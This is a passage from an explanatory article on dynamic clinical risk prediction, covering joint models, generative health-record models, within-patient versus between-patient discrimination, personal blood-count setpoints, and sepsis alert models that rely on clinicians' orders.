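The reading y is the patient's true value m plus an error ε. The population's average line has intercept β₀ and slope β₁, and the random effects b₀ᵢ and b₁ᵢ are patient i's deviations from it. The hazard model then makes the event rate depend on the true value, which nobody observes directly:

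hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) × exp(γwᵢ + α × mᵢ(t))

In this equation w stands for fixed characteristics such as sex, and α measures how strongly the marker's true value is linked to the event. For a patient who is free of the event at time t, the probability of still being free of it at a later time u is

πᵢ(u | t) = ∫ [Sᵢ(u | b) / Sᵢ(t | b)] × p(b | event-free at t, readings up to t) db

where S(t | b) is the probability that a patient with random effects b remains event-free up to t. The ratio S(u)/S(t) is the same calculation as 0.88/0.95 above. The integral averages this ratio over all the trajectories that the patient might be on, weighted by how well each fits the history so far. The patient's risk is one minus the result.

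A made-up example with only two kinds of patient shows how the formula works. At enrolment, 80% of patients have a stable marker and 20% have a rising one. From today, the two-year risk is 5% for a patient with a stable marker and 40% for one with a rising marker. One woman's readings are six times as likely if her marker is rising than if it is stable, which changes the odds of a rising marker from 1:4 to 6:4. She has also reached today without the event, as do 90% of patients with a stable marker but only 60% of those with a rising one. That multiplies the odds by two thirds, making them even. Her two-year risk is therefore the average of 5% and 40%, or 22.5%. A joint model makes the same calculation over a continuous range of marker levels and slopes.

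Selimi, Charalambous and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Joint Modelling of Longitudinal Creatinine Trajectories in Children with Auto-Immune Disorders*, applied the method to 514 children at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The event was acute kidney injury, chronic kidney disease or death, and it occurred in 57 children. At the one-year landmark, the model gave one patient a fairly low risk for the coming year. By year two, the patient's creatinine had fallen and so had the risk. At 2.3 years, a sharp rise in creatinine raised the risk well above both earlier figures. In cross-validation, AUCs at the six-month landmark ranged from 0.80 to 0.87, but the researchers urge caution because 89% of the children had no recorded event.

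This flexibility rests on several assumptions. The central one is that, once the random effects are known, the readings and the event time are independent, so that any connection between them runs through the modelled trajectory. An infection that raised a child's creatinine for a week and also damaged the kidneys directly would violate this. The trajectory must also have roughly the right shape. For multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, Alvares, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Joint Model of Multiple Nonlinear Longitudinal and Competing Risks Outcomes*, used a curve that can fall as treatment works and rise again at relapse. And the researcher must choose which feature of the trajectory drives the risk. Selimi and colleagues compared seven models and got the best fit by using accumulated exposure to creatinine instead of its current level. (Researchers who do not want to bet on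 one choice can average several joint models.)

Estimating the trajectories first and then putting them into the hazard model as if they were known is faster than fitting everything at once, but it biased the results in several studies that Alvares and colleagues cite. One reason is that the patients who die soonest have the fewest readings, so the first step has too little data on the steepest declines. Alvares and colleagues' own method, which is also faster than fitting everything at once, re-estimates the random effects in the second step using the survival data as well. They applied it to 5,490 myeloma patients.

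#### A reading that may be wrong

Doctors have good reason to distrust a method that reacts to every laboratory result. *Dynamic predictions of kidney graft survival in the presence of longitudinal outliers* (Asar, Fournier and Dantan, 2019) gives an example from a French transplant cohort. A woman's first three creatinine readings were 93, 110 and 115 µmol/L, and her fourth, about four years after the transplant, was 209. The estimated chance that her graft would last another five years was 0.35 under a joint model with normally distributed errors, but 0.77 under a model with heavier-tailed distributions, which give extreme readings a higher probability.

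The researchers describe the first model as overreacting. But the next reading was 195, so the rise was real. The heavier-tailed model then lowered its estimate too. The graft failed at 9.3 years, a few months after the five-year period ended. One outcome cannot show which estimate was better, and both had very wide intervals (0.01 to 0.78 and 0.08 to 0.92). The example does show how much an estimate can depend on a technical assumption that neither doctor nor patient would see.

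The heavier-tailed models did better on average in 2,523 validation patients. However, the version with the best AUC allowed for unusual patients but not for unusual readings, and it also gave this woman 0.35. By one measure, calibration was poor for every version and landmark. The slope of the line relating predicted to observed risk, ideally 1, was between 0.46 and 0.64.

#### Patients who have more tests

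The children at Great Ormond Street had between 2 and 313 creatinine readings each. Doctors presumably tested children more often when they seemed ill, so the number and timing of the readings carry information about risk beyond their values. A standard joint model leaves that information out. Uneven timing does little harm if doctors decide when to test based on earlier readings and other data in the model. But if they test because a child looks ill and this isn't recorded, the estimated trajectories can be wrong, because the readings cluster in the weeks when the child was ill.

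One answer is to use the pattern of testing as a predictor. The neural network MATCH-Net, for example, uses which measurements are missing as well as the values of those that are present. This may well improve predictions in the hospital whose records trained the network. But the patient's estimated risk then depends partly on that hospital's testing habits, and a new policy of monthly blood tests for everyone could change the estimate even if the patient's kidney function stayed the same.

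### How much fresh measurements improve accuracy

The clearest demonstration is in *A tutorial on evaluating time-varying discrimination accuracy for survival models* (Bansal and Heagerty, 2017), which used data from a Mayo Clinic trial that ran from 1974 to 1984. The trial included 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a disease that slowly destroys the bile ducts, and 125 of them died. The risk score combined age, swelling and three blood measures. For each point in time, Bansal and Heagerty calculated an AUC that compares patients who died then with patients who lived longer. They treated the 19 patients who received a liver transplant as leaving the study on the day of the transplant, because the score is meant to give the risk of death without a transplant.

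| Score | AUC at 1 year (95% interval) | AUC at 6 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated once, at enrolment | 0.88 (0.80 to 0.90) | 0.66 (0.62 to 0.78) |
| Recalculated from the latest blood tests | 0.92 (0.88 to 0.96) | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.92) |

The weights in the recalculated score came from the enrolment data and never changed, so updating changed the patients' risks but not the model. Fresh readings even made up for the absence of bilirubin, the most familiar marker of liver failure, since the recalculated score did almost as well without it. The comparison slightly favours updating, because Bansal and Heagerty used cross-validation to protect the enrolment score from overfitting but tested the recalculated score on the same patients whose data had set its weights. With five predictors and 125 deaths, overfitting can hardly explain a gap of 0.23 at year six.

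In a much larger study of blood clots in cancer patients, new data did not help on their own. He, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning model to dynamically predict cancer-associated thromboembolism*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on the records of 80,808 US veterans who were starting drug treatment. The model predicted clots in each of the next four quarters from all records up to the start of that quarter. Its AUC rose from 0.68 in the first quarter to 0.77 in the fourth, while an existing score stayed between 0.61 and 0.65. In 9,752 patients at a Houston hospital system, most of them women and much younger than the veterans, the model's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.74. But the improvement disappeared when the researchers applied the first quarter's weights to later quarters. Adding new data without refitting the model is therefore not always enough,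 and landmarking has an advantage here because it fits separate weights for each stage. Perhaps the signs that precede a clot in the first weeks of chemotherapy differ from those nine months later, whereas the signs of a failing liver are much the same at any stage.

Even with an AUC of 0.77, few of the patients the model flagged had a clot. In the fourth quarter, it flagged 5,062 of the 11,681 veterans in the test set as high risk, and 85 of those (1.7%) had a clot. The existing score flagged 3,920, of whom 57 had a clot.

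Zou, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate prediction of HCC risk after SVR*, followed 400 Chinese patients with cirrhosis whose hepatitis C had been cured, to predict who would develop liver cancer. One model used the blood tests from enrolment, and another used all the tests from the first three years. The first model gave similar estimates for two patients with similar results at enrolment. By year three, the second model gave one of them a sharply rising risk and the other a fairly low one. The patient with the rising risk developed cancer 4.85 years after enrolment, and the other was still free of it at 5.65 years.

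The researchers chose those two patients as an illustration, so they are weak evidence. In the validation set, the AUC for cancer in the year after year three was 0.95 with the repeated tests and 0.61 with the enrolment tests, but only 11 of the 120 validation patients developed cancer at any time. When the researchers instead predicted each patient's outcome from the data on all the others, the AUC was 0.85 for one year ahead and 0.72 for two or three. The comparison with the enrolment tests also favours the repeated tests, because the enrolment tests were three years old by then. A fairer comparison would have used the latest test alone. Something close to this exists for one marker, alpha-fetoprotein, which liver tumours often produce. A model that used only this marker had an AUC of 0.83 for the first year but only 0.64 for three years, which suggests that part of the short-term success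 comes from detecting cancers that are already there.

In other cohorts the average gain is modest. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Prognostic Models for Colorectal Cancer With Liver Metastases*, studied 976 patients after surgery and added repeated readings of nine blood markers to a model that already had the preoperative readings. In cross-validation, the AUC for progression-free survival rose from 0.696 to 0.737 at one year, but only from 0.724 to 0.726 at five years. In 218 patients from another hospital, the five-year AUC rose much more, from 0.759 to 0.850, but the Brier score worsened very slightly, from 0.139 to 0.142. When ranking improves and the Brier score does not, calibration has usually worsened, although the researchers describe their calibration plots as good. The repeated readings came from the 12 months after surgery, and follow-up also started at surgery,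 so some readings may overlap in time with the events counted in the one-year figures, which a landmark analysis would not allow.

New measurements can change some patients' estimated risk substantially even when the average gain in performance is small. If most patients' markers stay flat, the new readings leave most estimates about the same, and large changes for a few patients hardly affect the AUC. The average gain doesn't show whether those large changes were right. To find out, researchers would have to compare the outcomes of the patients whose estimates changed most with both their old and new estimates.

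### Models trained on whole health records

Landmarking and joint models usually follow a few markers and one kind of event. Since 2025, researchers have also published generative models that predict a patient's entire future medical record from their past record. The best known is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants and described in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*.

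Delphi-2M represents a patient's medical history as a sequence of coded entries, each with an age, such as a first diagnosis of asthma at 12 and of high blood pressure at 51. It also takes sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol use as inputs. From the sequence so far, the model calculates a daily rate λₖ for each of more than 1,000 diseases and for death. If the rates stay constant until the next entry, that entry is disease k with probability λₖ/Σλ, and the average wait for it is 1/Σλ days. The program draws an entry and a waiting time at random, adds them to the record and repeats until it has simulated years of a possible future. The patient's estimated stroke risk is the share of simulated futures that contain a stroke.

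To update a patient's risk in this framework, the program only has to add the new diagnosis to the sequence and recalculate the rates. The sequence also includes "no event" entries, inserted at random about once every five years, so that the estimates keep changing even when a person stays healthy.

Delphi-2M's average AUC across diseases, among people of the same age and sex, was about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years away. Predicted rates closely matched observed cases within five-year age groups. Without refitting, the average AUC was 0.67 in 1.93 million Danes, compared with 0.69 in later UK Biobank data. Individual simulated futures are much less accurate. In the first simulated year, 17% of diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone. For diabetes, the model did worse than HbA1c, a single blood test of long-term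 sugar levels. Delphi-2M does not include blood tests, so it lacks the repeated readings that a joint model uses.

Uneven hospital records create the same problem as uneven testing, but on a larger scale. UK Biobank has hospital records for some participants and periods but not others. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M's predicted rates are on average ten times higher in people who already have another hospital entry. Part of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think part of it is an artefact of how the data were assembled. The model cannot separate the two effects for a given patient.

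Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained a family of models called Comet on far more data, covering laboratory results and drugs as well as diagnoses for 118 million US patients. The largest version gave well-calibrated probabilities for how many times a patient would visit a clinic or hospital in the next year, and calibration improved with model size. It predicted most outcomes in type 2 diabetes better than models built for a single task, but it did worse than such models on the diagnoses that follow high cholesterol, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

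Simulation adds random error to a patient's estimated risk. For the visit counts, Waxler and colleagues simulated 25 futures per patient. At that number, an estimated risk of 10% has a standard error of 6 percentage points from the random draws alone, so the same patient could get 4% on one run and 16% on the next. A thousand futures would cut the standard error to about 1 percentage point. The random error hardly affects a calibration plot, where each point averages over many patients, but it could easily move one patient's estimate across a treatment threshold.

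Successors to Delphi-2M appeared throughout 2026. *TWICE* (2026), a paper on a generative model for intensive care, describes DT-Transformer, which adapts Delphi-2M's design to 1.7 million patients at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and predicts the next diagnosis among 896 categories. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) introduced HealthFormer, a model that uses bodily measurements. A Cox model built on HealthFormer's summary of UK Biobank participants at enrolment reached a concordance, a form of AUC for survival data, of 0.83 for cardiovascular death. The intensive-care model and HealthFormer also simulate treatments, which requires knowledge of cause and effect as well as of which events tend to follow others.

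Studies of such models find good ranking more often than good calibration, which needs separate work. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a transformer that read sequences of blood tests ranked patients better than logistic regression. After each model's estimates were rescaled to fit the observed event rates in each diagnosis group, logistic regression was as well calibrated as the transformer.

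Without such rescaling, the estimates can be badly wrong. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) reports on a language model fine-tuned on one hospital's records to predict type 2 diabetes within a year. The model's average estimate was 21.3%, but only about 6.0% of patients developed the disease. Recalibration, a form of model updating, brought the Brier score to 0.054, which the paper presents as a sign of good calibration. But giving every patient the same estimate of 6% would score 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.056. The model ranked patients by risk better than chance, with an AUC of 0.74, but its Brier score was only a few per cent better than the score from giving everyone the same estimate.

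## Differences between patients and changes within one patient

Most AUCs for updated risk scores, including the 0.89 for the recalculated Mayo Clinic liver score, measure how well the score ranks different patients by risk. A doctor who sees the same woman with cirrhosis every three months also needs to know whether her risk has risen since her last visit, and a model that ranks patients well may not show this.

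### Frail and robust patients

Suppose a ward has ten frail patients and ten robust ones, and all of them stay for ten days. Each frail patient has an event, such as a dangerous drop in blood pressure, on 4 of the 10 days, and the robust patients have none. A model whose only input is frailty gives every frail patient a daily risk of 0.4 and every robust patient a daily risk of 0. It is perfectly calibrated, because events occur on 40 of the 100 patient-days for frail patients and on none of the 100 for robust patients.

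The pooled AUC takes the 200 days from all patients and pairs each of the 40 event days with each of the 160 event-free days, which makes 6,400 pairs. In 4,000 of them, the event-free day belongs to a robust patient, so the event day has the higher estimate. In the other 2,400, both days belong to frail patients and the estimates tie, which counts as half. The pooled AUC is therefore (4,000 + 1,200)/6,400, or 0.81. Within any one frail patient, however, all ten days have the same estimate, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. The estimates can't help a nurse decide on which days to check this patient hourly.

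Between-patient discrimination uses only pairs of days from different patients, and within-patient discrimination uses only pairs from the same patient. The pooled figure is a weighted average of the two:

pooled AUC = λ × within-patient AUC + (1 − λ) × between-patient AUC

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both measurements come from the same patient. Each frail patient supplies 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, so λ is 240/6,400, or less than 4%. The between-patient AUC is 0.82. With ten times as many patients of each kind, λ would fall to 0.4%. In a large cohort, the pooled AUC therefore reflects almost entirely comparisons between patients, however many measurements each patient has.

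*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the same formula for language models that attempt each of many problems several times, and notes that λ is exactly zero when there is only one attempt per problem. λ is also zero for a clinical model that scores each patient once. QRISK3's AUC of 0.88 in women gives no information about whether the score rises when a woman's risk rises.

A second model for the same ward uses a daily warning sign but not frailty. Suppose the sign appears on 25 of the 40 event days and never on an event-free day. The model gives a risk of 1 on days with the sign and 15/175, or about 0.09, on all other days. Its pooled AUC is again 0.81, and its average AUC within the frail patients is also 0.81. The Brier score differs between the two models (0.12 for the first and 0.07 for the second), but it does not show that the difference lies in timing.

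The frailty model is still useful because between-patient discrimination helps a hospital decide whom to watch, for instance which patients should get one of ten monitored beds. Within-patient discrimination matters for deciding when to act, but it can only be calculated for patients who have both kinds of day, which excludes the robust patients. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026) compares the two measures on people doing physical exercises and concludes that neither is always the right one for judging a model in use.

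Real models often resemble a mixture of the two invented ones. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* reports a pooled AUC of 0.83 for a model that uses phone screenshots to estimate whether the phone's owner is having suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replaced each estimate with that person's average estimate, which removes all information about timing, the AUC was 0.86. Among the 39 of 64 participants who had suicidal thoughts at some assessments but not at others, the median within-person AUC was 0.70. The model distinguished worse moments from better ones to some extent, but a model could reach the pooled AUC without that ability.

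A model's performance can also vary between people. In *Passive data do not improve prediction or detection of alcohol consumption*, a 90-day study of people with major depression, the AUC for drinking averaged 0.69 within participants, but about one participant in eight had an AUC of 0.5 or lower. An app that used the model to time its support would do no better than chance for those people.

### Why group patterns can fail within a person

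When a man's blood pressure rises by 10 mmHg and his doctor recalculates his QRISK3 score, the new score is the event rate among otherwise similar men with the higher pressure. The increase in the score matches the increase in his own risk only if a rise within one man corresponds to the same change in risk as an equal difference between two men. Researchers cannot test this by fitting a model to one record per patient.

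The relation between two variables across people can have the opposite sign from the relation within one person. People who run regularly have lower blood pressure on average than people who don't, but each runner's blood pressure rises during a run. Group results are certain to apply to individuals only under a condition called ergodicity, which roughly means that everyone follows the same process and its statistical properties don't change over time. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives a medical example. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but when researchers followed 30 individuals separately, the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

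The best-known test of the assumption is by Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), who compared group and individual statistics in six samples. *Person, Population, Mechanism* reports that they found up to four times as much variance in individuals as in groups, and that correlations within people differed clearly from those between people. Fear and avoidance, for example, had only positive correlations between people, but the results varied much more within individuals. One subgroup had no correlation, and a few people had a negative one, so they seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

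There are two reasons not to conclude too much from this. First, a particular relation found in a group can also hold within individuals without ergodicity, the condition that guarantees group results carry over. For example, frail and robust patients have very different average risks, but a fever might multiply the risk by the same factor in both. Second, chance makes individuals look more different than they are. A correlation calculated from 50 days of one person's data has a standard error of up to about 0.14 even if the days are independent, so some people's estimates would be far from the true correlation even if it were the same for everybody.

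Weights estimated from differences between patients sometimes work for later measurements, as the enrolment weights of the Mayo Clinic liver score did, but that test still ranked patients against each other. Researchers need repeated measurements of the same people to find out whether a weight applies to changes within a patient, and the result may differ between variables such as creatinine and mood.

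### A patient's own normal range

Laboratories usually flag a blood result when it falls outside the range for healthy adults. That range is wide, partly because healthy adults differ from one another. In *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype*, Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues (2023) used 20 years of outpatient records from the Mass General Brigham hospitals to measure how much one person's values vary. They selected people with at least five blood counts, each taken far in time from any other blood test, and estimated each person's setpoint, the value around which their healthy readings fluctuate.

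Over the 20 years, a person's values varied only 30% to 70% as much as values varied between people, depending on the measure. This is why a patient's own earlier readings deserve a large weight when a doctor estimates her usual level, or setpoint. The personal 95% range was typically less than half as wide as the population's. For example, one patient's white cell count stayed mostly between 4.5 and 8.1 thousand per microlitre, while the hospital's normal range ran from 4.5 to 11.0. A count of 10 thousand would be normal by the hospital's range but unusual for this patient. Across nine blood measures, only 2% of the cohort had every setpoint within the average patient's personal ranges.

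Deviations from the setpoint predicted death. Foy and colleagues calculated white cell setpoints from 2002 to 2006 and compared them with each person's worst outpatient result in 2007. One-year mortality was highest (6.9%) in people with a high setpoint and a low current count, and second highest (4.5%) in people with a low setpoint and a high current count. For every measure except one, a result outside the personal range was associated with a larger increase in mortality over ten years than a result outside the hospital's range, and most of these differences were statistically significant. The study later appeared in Nature, and Mass General Brigham's *Personalized Blood Count Could Lead to Early Intervention for Common Diseases* adds that the risk of several diseases differed two- to fourfold between patients with different setpoints.

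Setpoints are probably somewhat less stable over 20 years in ordinary patients than in the study. The researchers included only people who were alive at the end of the period and had never spent more than 48 hours in hospital during it, which excluded many whose blood counts drifted because they became seriously ill. Setpoints also shift for harmless reasons, such as menopause or pregnancy. A new patient with no earlier results has no personal range.

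### Personal and population models

A personal range needs only a patient's average and spread, while a personal model is also meant to learn which signs precede a change in that patient. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested such models in 242 psychotherapy outpatients in Berlin. The patients rated their sadness, anxiety, anger and guilt on a scale from 1 to 7, up to eight times a day for two weeks. The models predicted each rating from the previous two hours of heart rate, steps, activity and location, and from the time and the weather. The table gives the average error in points on the rating scale.

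| Prediction | Later ratings of known patients | Ratings of new patients |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all patients | 0.943 | 0.874 |
| Population model (random forest) | 0.932 | 0.867 |
| Each patient's own average | 0.600 | 0.682 |
| Random forest with a personal level for each patient | 0.596 | 0.857 |

The personal model beat the population model by a wide margin, but nearly all of its advantage came from knowing the patient's usual mood. The sensor data reduced the error by only 0.004 points. As in the example of the ward with frail and robust patients, a patient's average distinguishes her from other patients but doesn't show when she will feel worse. Comparing a personal model only with a population model can make it look far better at predicting when a patient will feel worse than it is. Comparing it with the patient's own average is fairer.

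Other studies had similar results. In *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, most of the best compromise model's predictive power came from the participant's identity. In *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, population models using sensor data did significantly worse than predicting each person's mean. A year of data may help personal models. In *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, about three quarters of them beat a simple personal baseline, although some of the improvements were very small.

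The last column of the table shows results for the harder case of patients whose data were not used to fit the models. The figure of 0.682 is for predictions that used the first 80% of each new patient's own ratings. Without any ratings, the personal model had no starting level for the patient and did hardly better than predicting the average of all patients. Adding fixed characteristics, such as age and medication, raised the errors to between 0.92 and 0.93, which is worse than predicting the same mood for everyone.

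Population models can also perform about as well as personal models when some personal data exist. *Explainable hypoglycemia prediction models through dynamic structured grammatical evolution* compared the two kinds for predicting dangerously low blood sugar. Personal models were best at detecting low readings, but the population model nearly matched them over short periods and was as good or better at recognising when no low reading was coming. The paper recommends a population model when a patient has too few data to train a personal one. For people giving up smoking, *Optimising supervised machine learning algorithms predicting cigarette cravings and lapses* found that adding a person's own data did not consistently improve predictions, and suggests a group model as a practical starting point. Personal models performed better in *Development of personalized machine learning models for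 predicting panic attacks*, a study of 39 students, but they were only 1.17 times as good as chance.

A sensible compromise is to train a model on the group first, then adapt it to the patient as data arrive. *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients* had only ten days of data from each of 84 children. The best results came from a network that the researchers trained first on data from 380 adults, then on the children's combined data, and finally on each child's own data.

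### Scores that rise because doctors have acted

Even a score that rises as a patient gets sicker may rise too late to be useful, because medical records include doctors' actions as well as patients' conditions. The best-studied example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the record software in hundreds of US hospitals. Its first version recalculated each patient's score every 20 minutes and used antibiotics as one of its inputs. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered an antibiotic, the score could rise and set off an alert about a patient the doctor was already treating.

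Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the sepsis model's performance came from before the first sign of treatment. That sign was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to each of three moments.

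| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria. An evaluation that uses only scores from before the criteria were met therefore still includes many scores from after a doctor suspected sepsis.

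Stopping earlier leaves less information of every kind, so the loss of doctors' actions does not explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. By this rough comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop might have happened even without the loss of doctors' actions. An AUC of 0.47 is still no better than chance, which undermines the model as an early warning. According to Becker's Hospital Review, an Epic spokesperson replied that several organisations had studied the same model in different clinical workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes.

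Epic released a second version in 2022 that performs much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions up to the onset of sepsis, and between 0.80 and 0.90 for predictions up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. So the second version does not fail as the first did, even though *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication and procedures among its inputs. False alarms are still common. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

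These AUCs also depend on which scores researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They first used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86. Clinicians can't pick out those eight hours during a stay, however, because they don't yet know when onset will be. When the researchers instead tested hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

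Many hospitals silence further alerts for a while after the first. With an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, which Tuttle and colleagues attribute to early false alarms that blocked later, more relevant ones. Wong and colleagues found higher AUCs, 0.75 to 0.85, when they checked every score against what happened in the following 12 hours. Local tuning may explain part of the difference. Even the hourly figure from Boston is based on comparing different patients at the same hour of their stay. A within-patient AUC would compare a patient's scores shortly before her sepsis with her scores earlier in the stay.

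The time of onset is also a problem, because an alert can come before a patient meets the usual definition of sepsis but after a good doctor would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met that definition. In two of Wong and colleagues' four health systems, the typical correct alert came less than five hours before the patient met it.

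Doctors' actions are tempting inputs for a prediction model because they contain so much information about the patient. A bill for an intensive-care bed or an urgent scan, for example, reflects a doctor's judgement that the patient is very ill. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only demographic data, admission details and first-day charges, with no test results or vital signs. The AUC for death in hospital was 0.89, close to published results for models that use the full record.

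*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's reliance on clinicians' suspicion from data leakage, in which a model uses information that did not yet exist at the time of the prediction. An order for a lactate test is already in the record when the model uses it, so a check for leakage would not flag it. But the order exists only because somebody was suspicious. A model that depends on such orders may do well at a hospital with attentive staff and badly on an understaffed night shift, where a warning would be most valuable. It can still help rank patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

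Kamran and colleagues stopped the evaluation at the first order, but this is only a partial remedy. A worried nurse may take a patient's temperature more often long before anyone orders a test, and the record includes those extra readings. Yang and colleagues propose that independent reviewers read the record as it stood at successive moments, without knowing what happened next, and judge when the patient first departed from the expected course. For a patient three days after pancreatic surgery, for instance, the reviewers would see only the drain output and blood results available by six that morning. Researchers could then check whether the model's alert came after the change had become recognisable but before the team responded. The proposal is so far a framework without data, and it requires many hours of expert reading. However, it would directly test whether a score detects a change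 in one patient before her doctors do.

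## When the best model for the cohort is not the best for the patient

A hospital choosing between two risk models usually takes the one with the lower average error. Most of that average comes from the most common kind of patient, so the other model may be more accurate for rarer patients, and a patient's record sometimes already shows that she is one of them.

### How group errors make up the average

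Suppose that 90% of patients are typical and 10% are unusual. For each patient, take the squared difference between the model's estimate and her true risk, meaning here the event rate among patients who match her on everything relevant in the record. Statisticians call such a measure of error a loss, and the average loss is the sum of the group losses weighted by group size:

average loss = Σ (share of patients in group g) × (average loss in group g)

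| Patients | Share | Loss, model 1 | Loss, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Unusual | 10% | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| All | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0022 |

Model 1 performs better overall but clearly worse for the unusual patients. Its typical error for them is √0.010, or 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 for model 2.

Nobody observes the true risk r, but the Brier score measures the same difference between the models. For an estimate p, the expected value of (p − y)² is (p − r)² + r(1 − r), and the last term does not depend on the model. So model 1's expected Brier score is 0.0003 lower than model 2's over the whole cohort and 0.006 higher among the unusual patients.

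A hospital that could recognise every unusual patient would use both models and bring the average loss down to 0.0013. In practice it will have only a probability q that a given patient is unusual. Choosing model 2 saves 0.006 if she is unusual and costs 0.001 if she is typical, so it has the lower expected loss when

q / (1 − q) > 0.001 / 0.006

Model 2 is the better choice for her only if the odds that she is unusual are better than 1 to 6. For a patient about whom nothing else is known, the odds are 1 to 9, so model 1 is the right choice. Any evidence that she is unusual with a likelihood ratio above 1.5 would change the choice to model 2, and 1.5 is low by medical standards. Switching without real evidence increases the average loss, which would rise to 0.0020 if the hospital used model 2 for a random third of its patients.

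Showing that model 2 is better for unusual patients also takes data. Suppose their risk is 20%, and model 1 predicts 10% and model 2 predicts 13.7%. In 100 such patients, the expected difference in Brier score is about twice its standard error. A validation study of 1,000 patients would include about 100 of them, so it could detect the reversal, but only if the investigators analysed the unusual patients separately.

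### Conditions for a reversal

The link between a marker and the event may differ among patients. After prostate cancer surgery, for example, doctors measure a protein called PSA because a rising level can mean that the cancer is returning. Patients whose PSA rises may get salvage therapy, a further treatment that nearly always lowers the level for a while. A low reading after salvage therapy may therefore mean something different from the same reading in a man who never needed it. Rizopoulos and Taylor (2023), in *Optimizing Dynamic Predictions from Joint Models using Super Learning*, estimated separate links between PSA and metastasis before and after salvage therapy. The evidence that the best model for the cohort may not be the best for one patient comes from earlier patients, in whom researchers can test whether separate links predict better. The doctor then only needs to know whether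 the current patient has had salvage therapy.

A patient's type may also be rare in the development data. Fitting a model means minimising an average loss, so a type that makes up 1% of the cohort has little influence on the result. People with schizophrenia may be such a type in QRISK3, which includes them in a broad category for severe mental illness. Developers could publish the number of patients and events of each type, and a low count would be a warning sign. But a low count does not show that another model is better. That would require the other model to have been developed on more patients of this type, or to have performed better in a separate test on them.

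Risk at a particular clinic or in a particular region may differ from the average, and past outcomes there are the evidence for this. If 500 of a clinic's patients had an average estimated risk of 10%, about 50 should have had the event. If 75 did, the excess is nearly four standard errors, and the model probably underestimates the next patient's risk too.

Finally, a different model may fit a patient's history better than the one that fits most people. A doctor can check this without knowing any outcomes, by comparing the patient's readings so far with what each model would have predicted. Only this condition uses evidence about the patient herself rather than a group she belongs to, and one statistical method turns that evidence directly into weights for the models.

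### Weights that depend on the patient's history

*Combining Dynamic Predictions from Joint Models for Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data* (Rizopoulos, Hatfield and colleagues, 2013) uses data on 286 patients who had received a human tissue valve in the aortic position at a hospital in Rotterdam. These valves wear out. At follow-up visits, doctors took 1,241 readings of the aortic gradient, the pressure difference across the valve. The event was death or another operation, and it occurred in 125 patients.

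The researchers fitted five joint models, which all used the same kind of curve for the gradient but differed in which feature of the curve drives the risk:

- its current value
- its current value and slope
- its accumulated total since the operation
- an accumulated total that gives recent values more weight
- the patient's random effects

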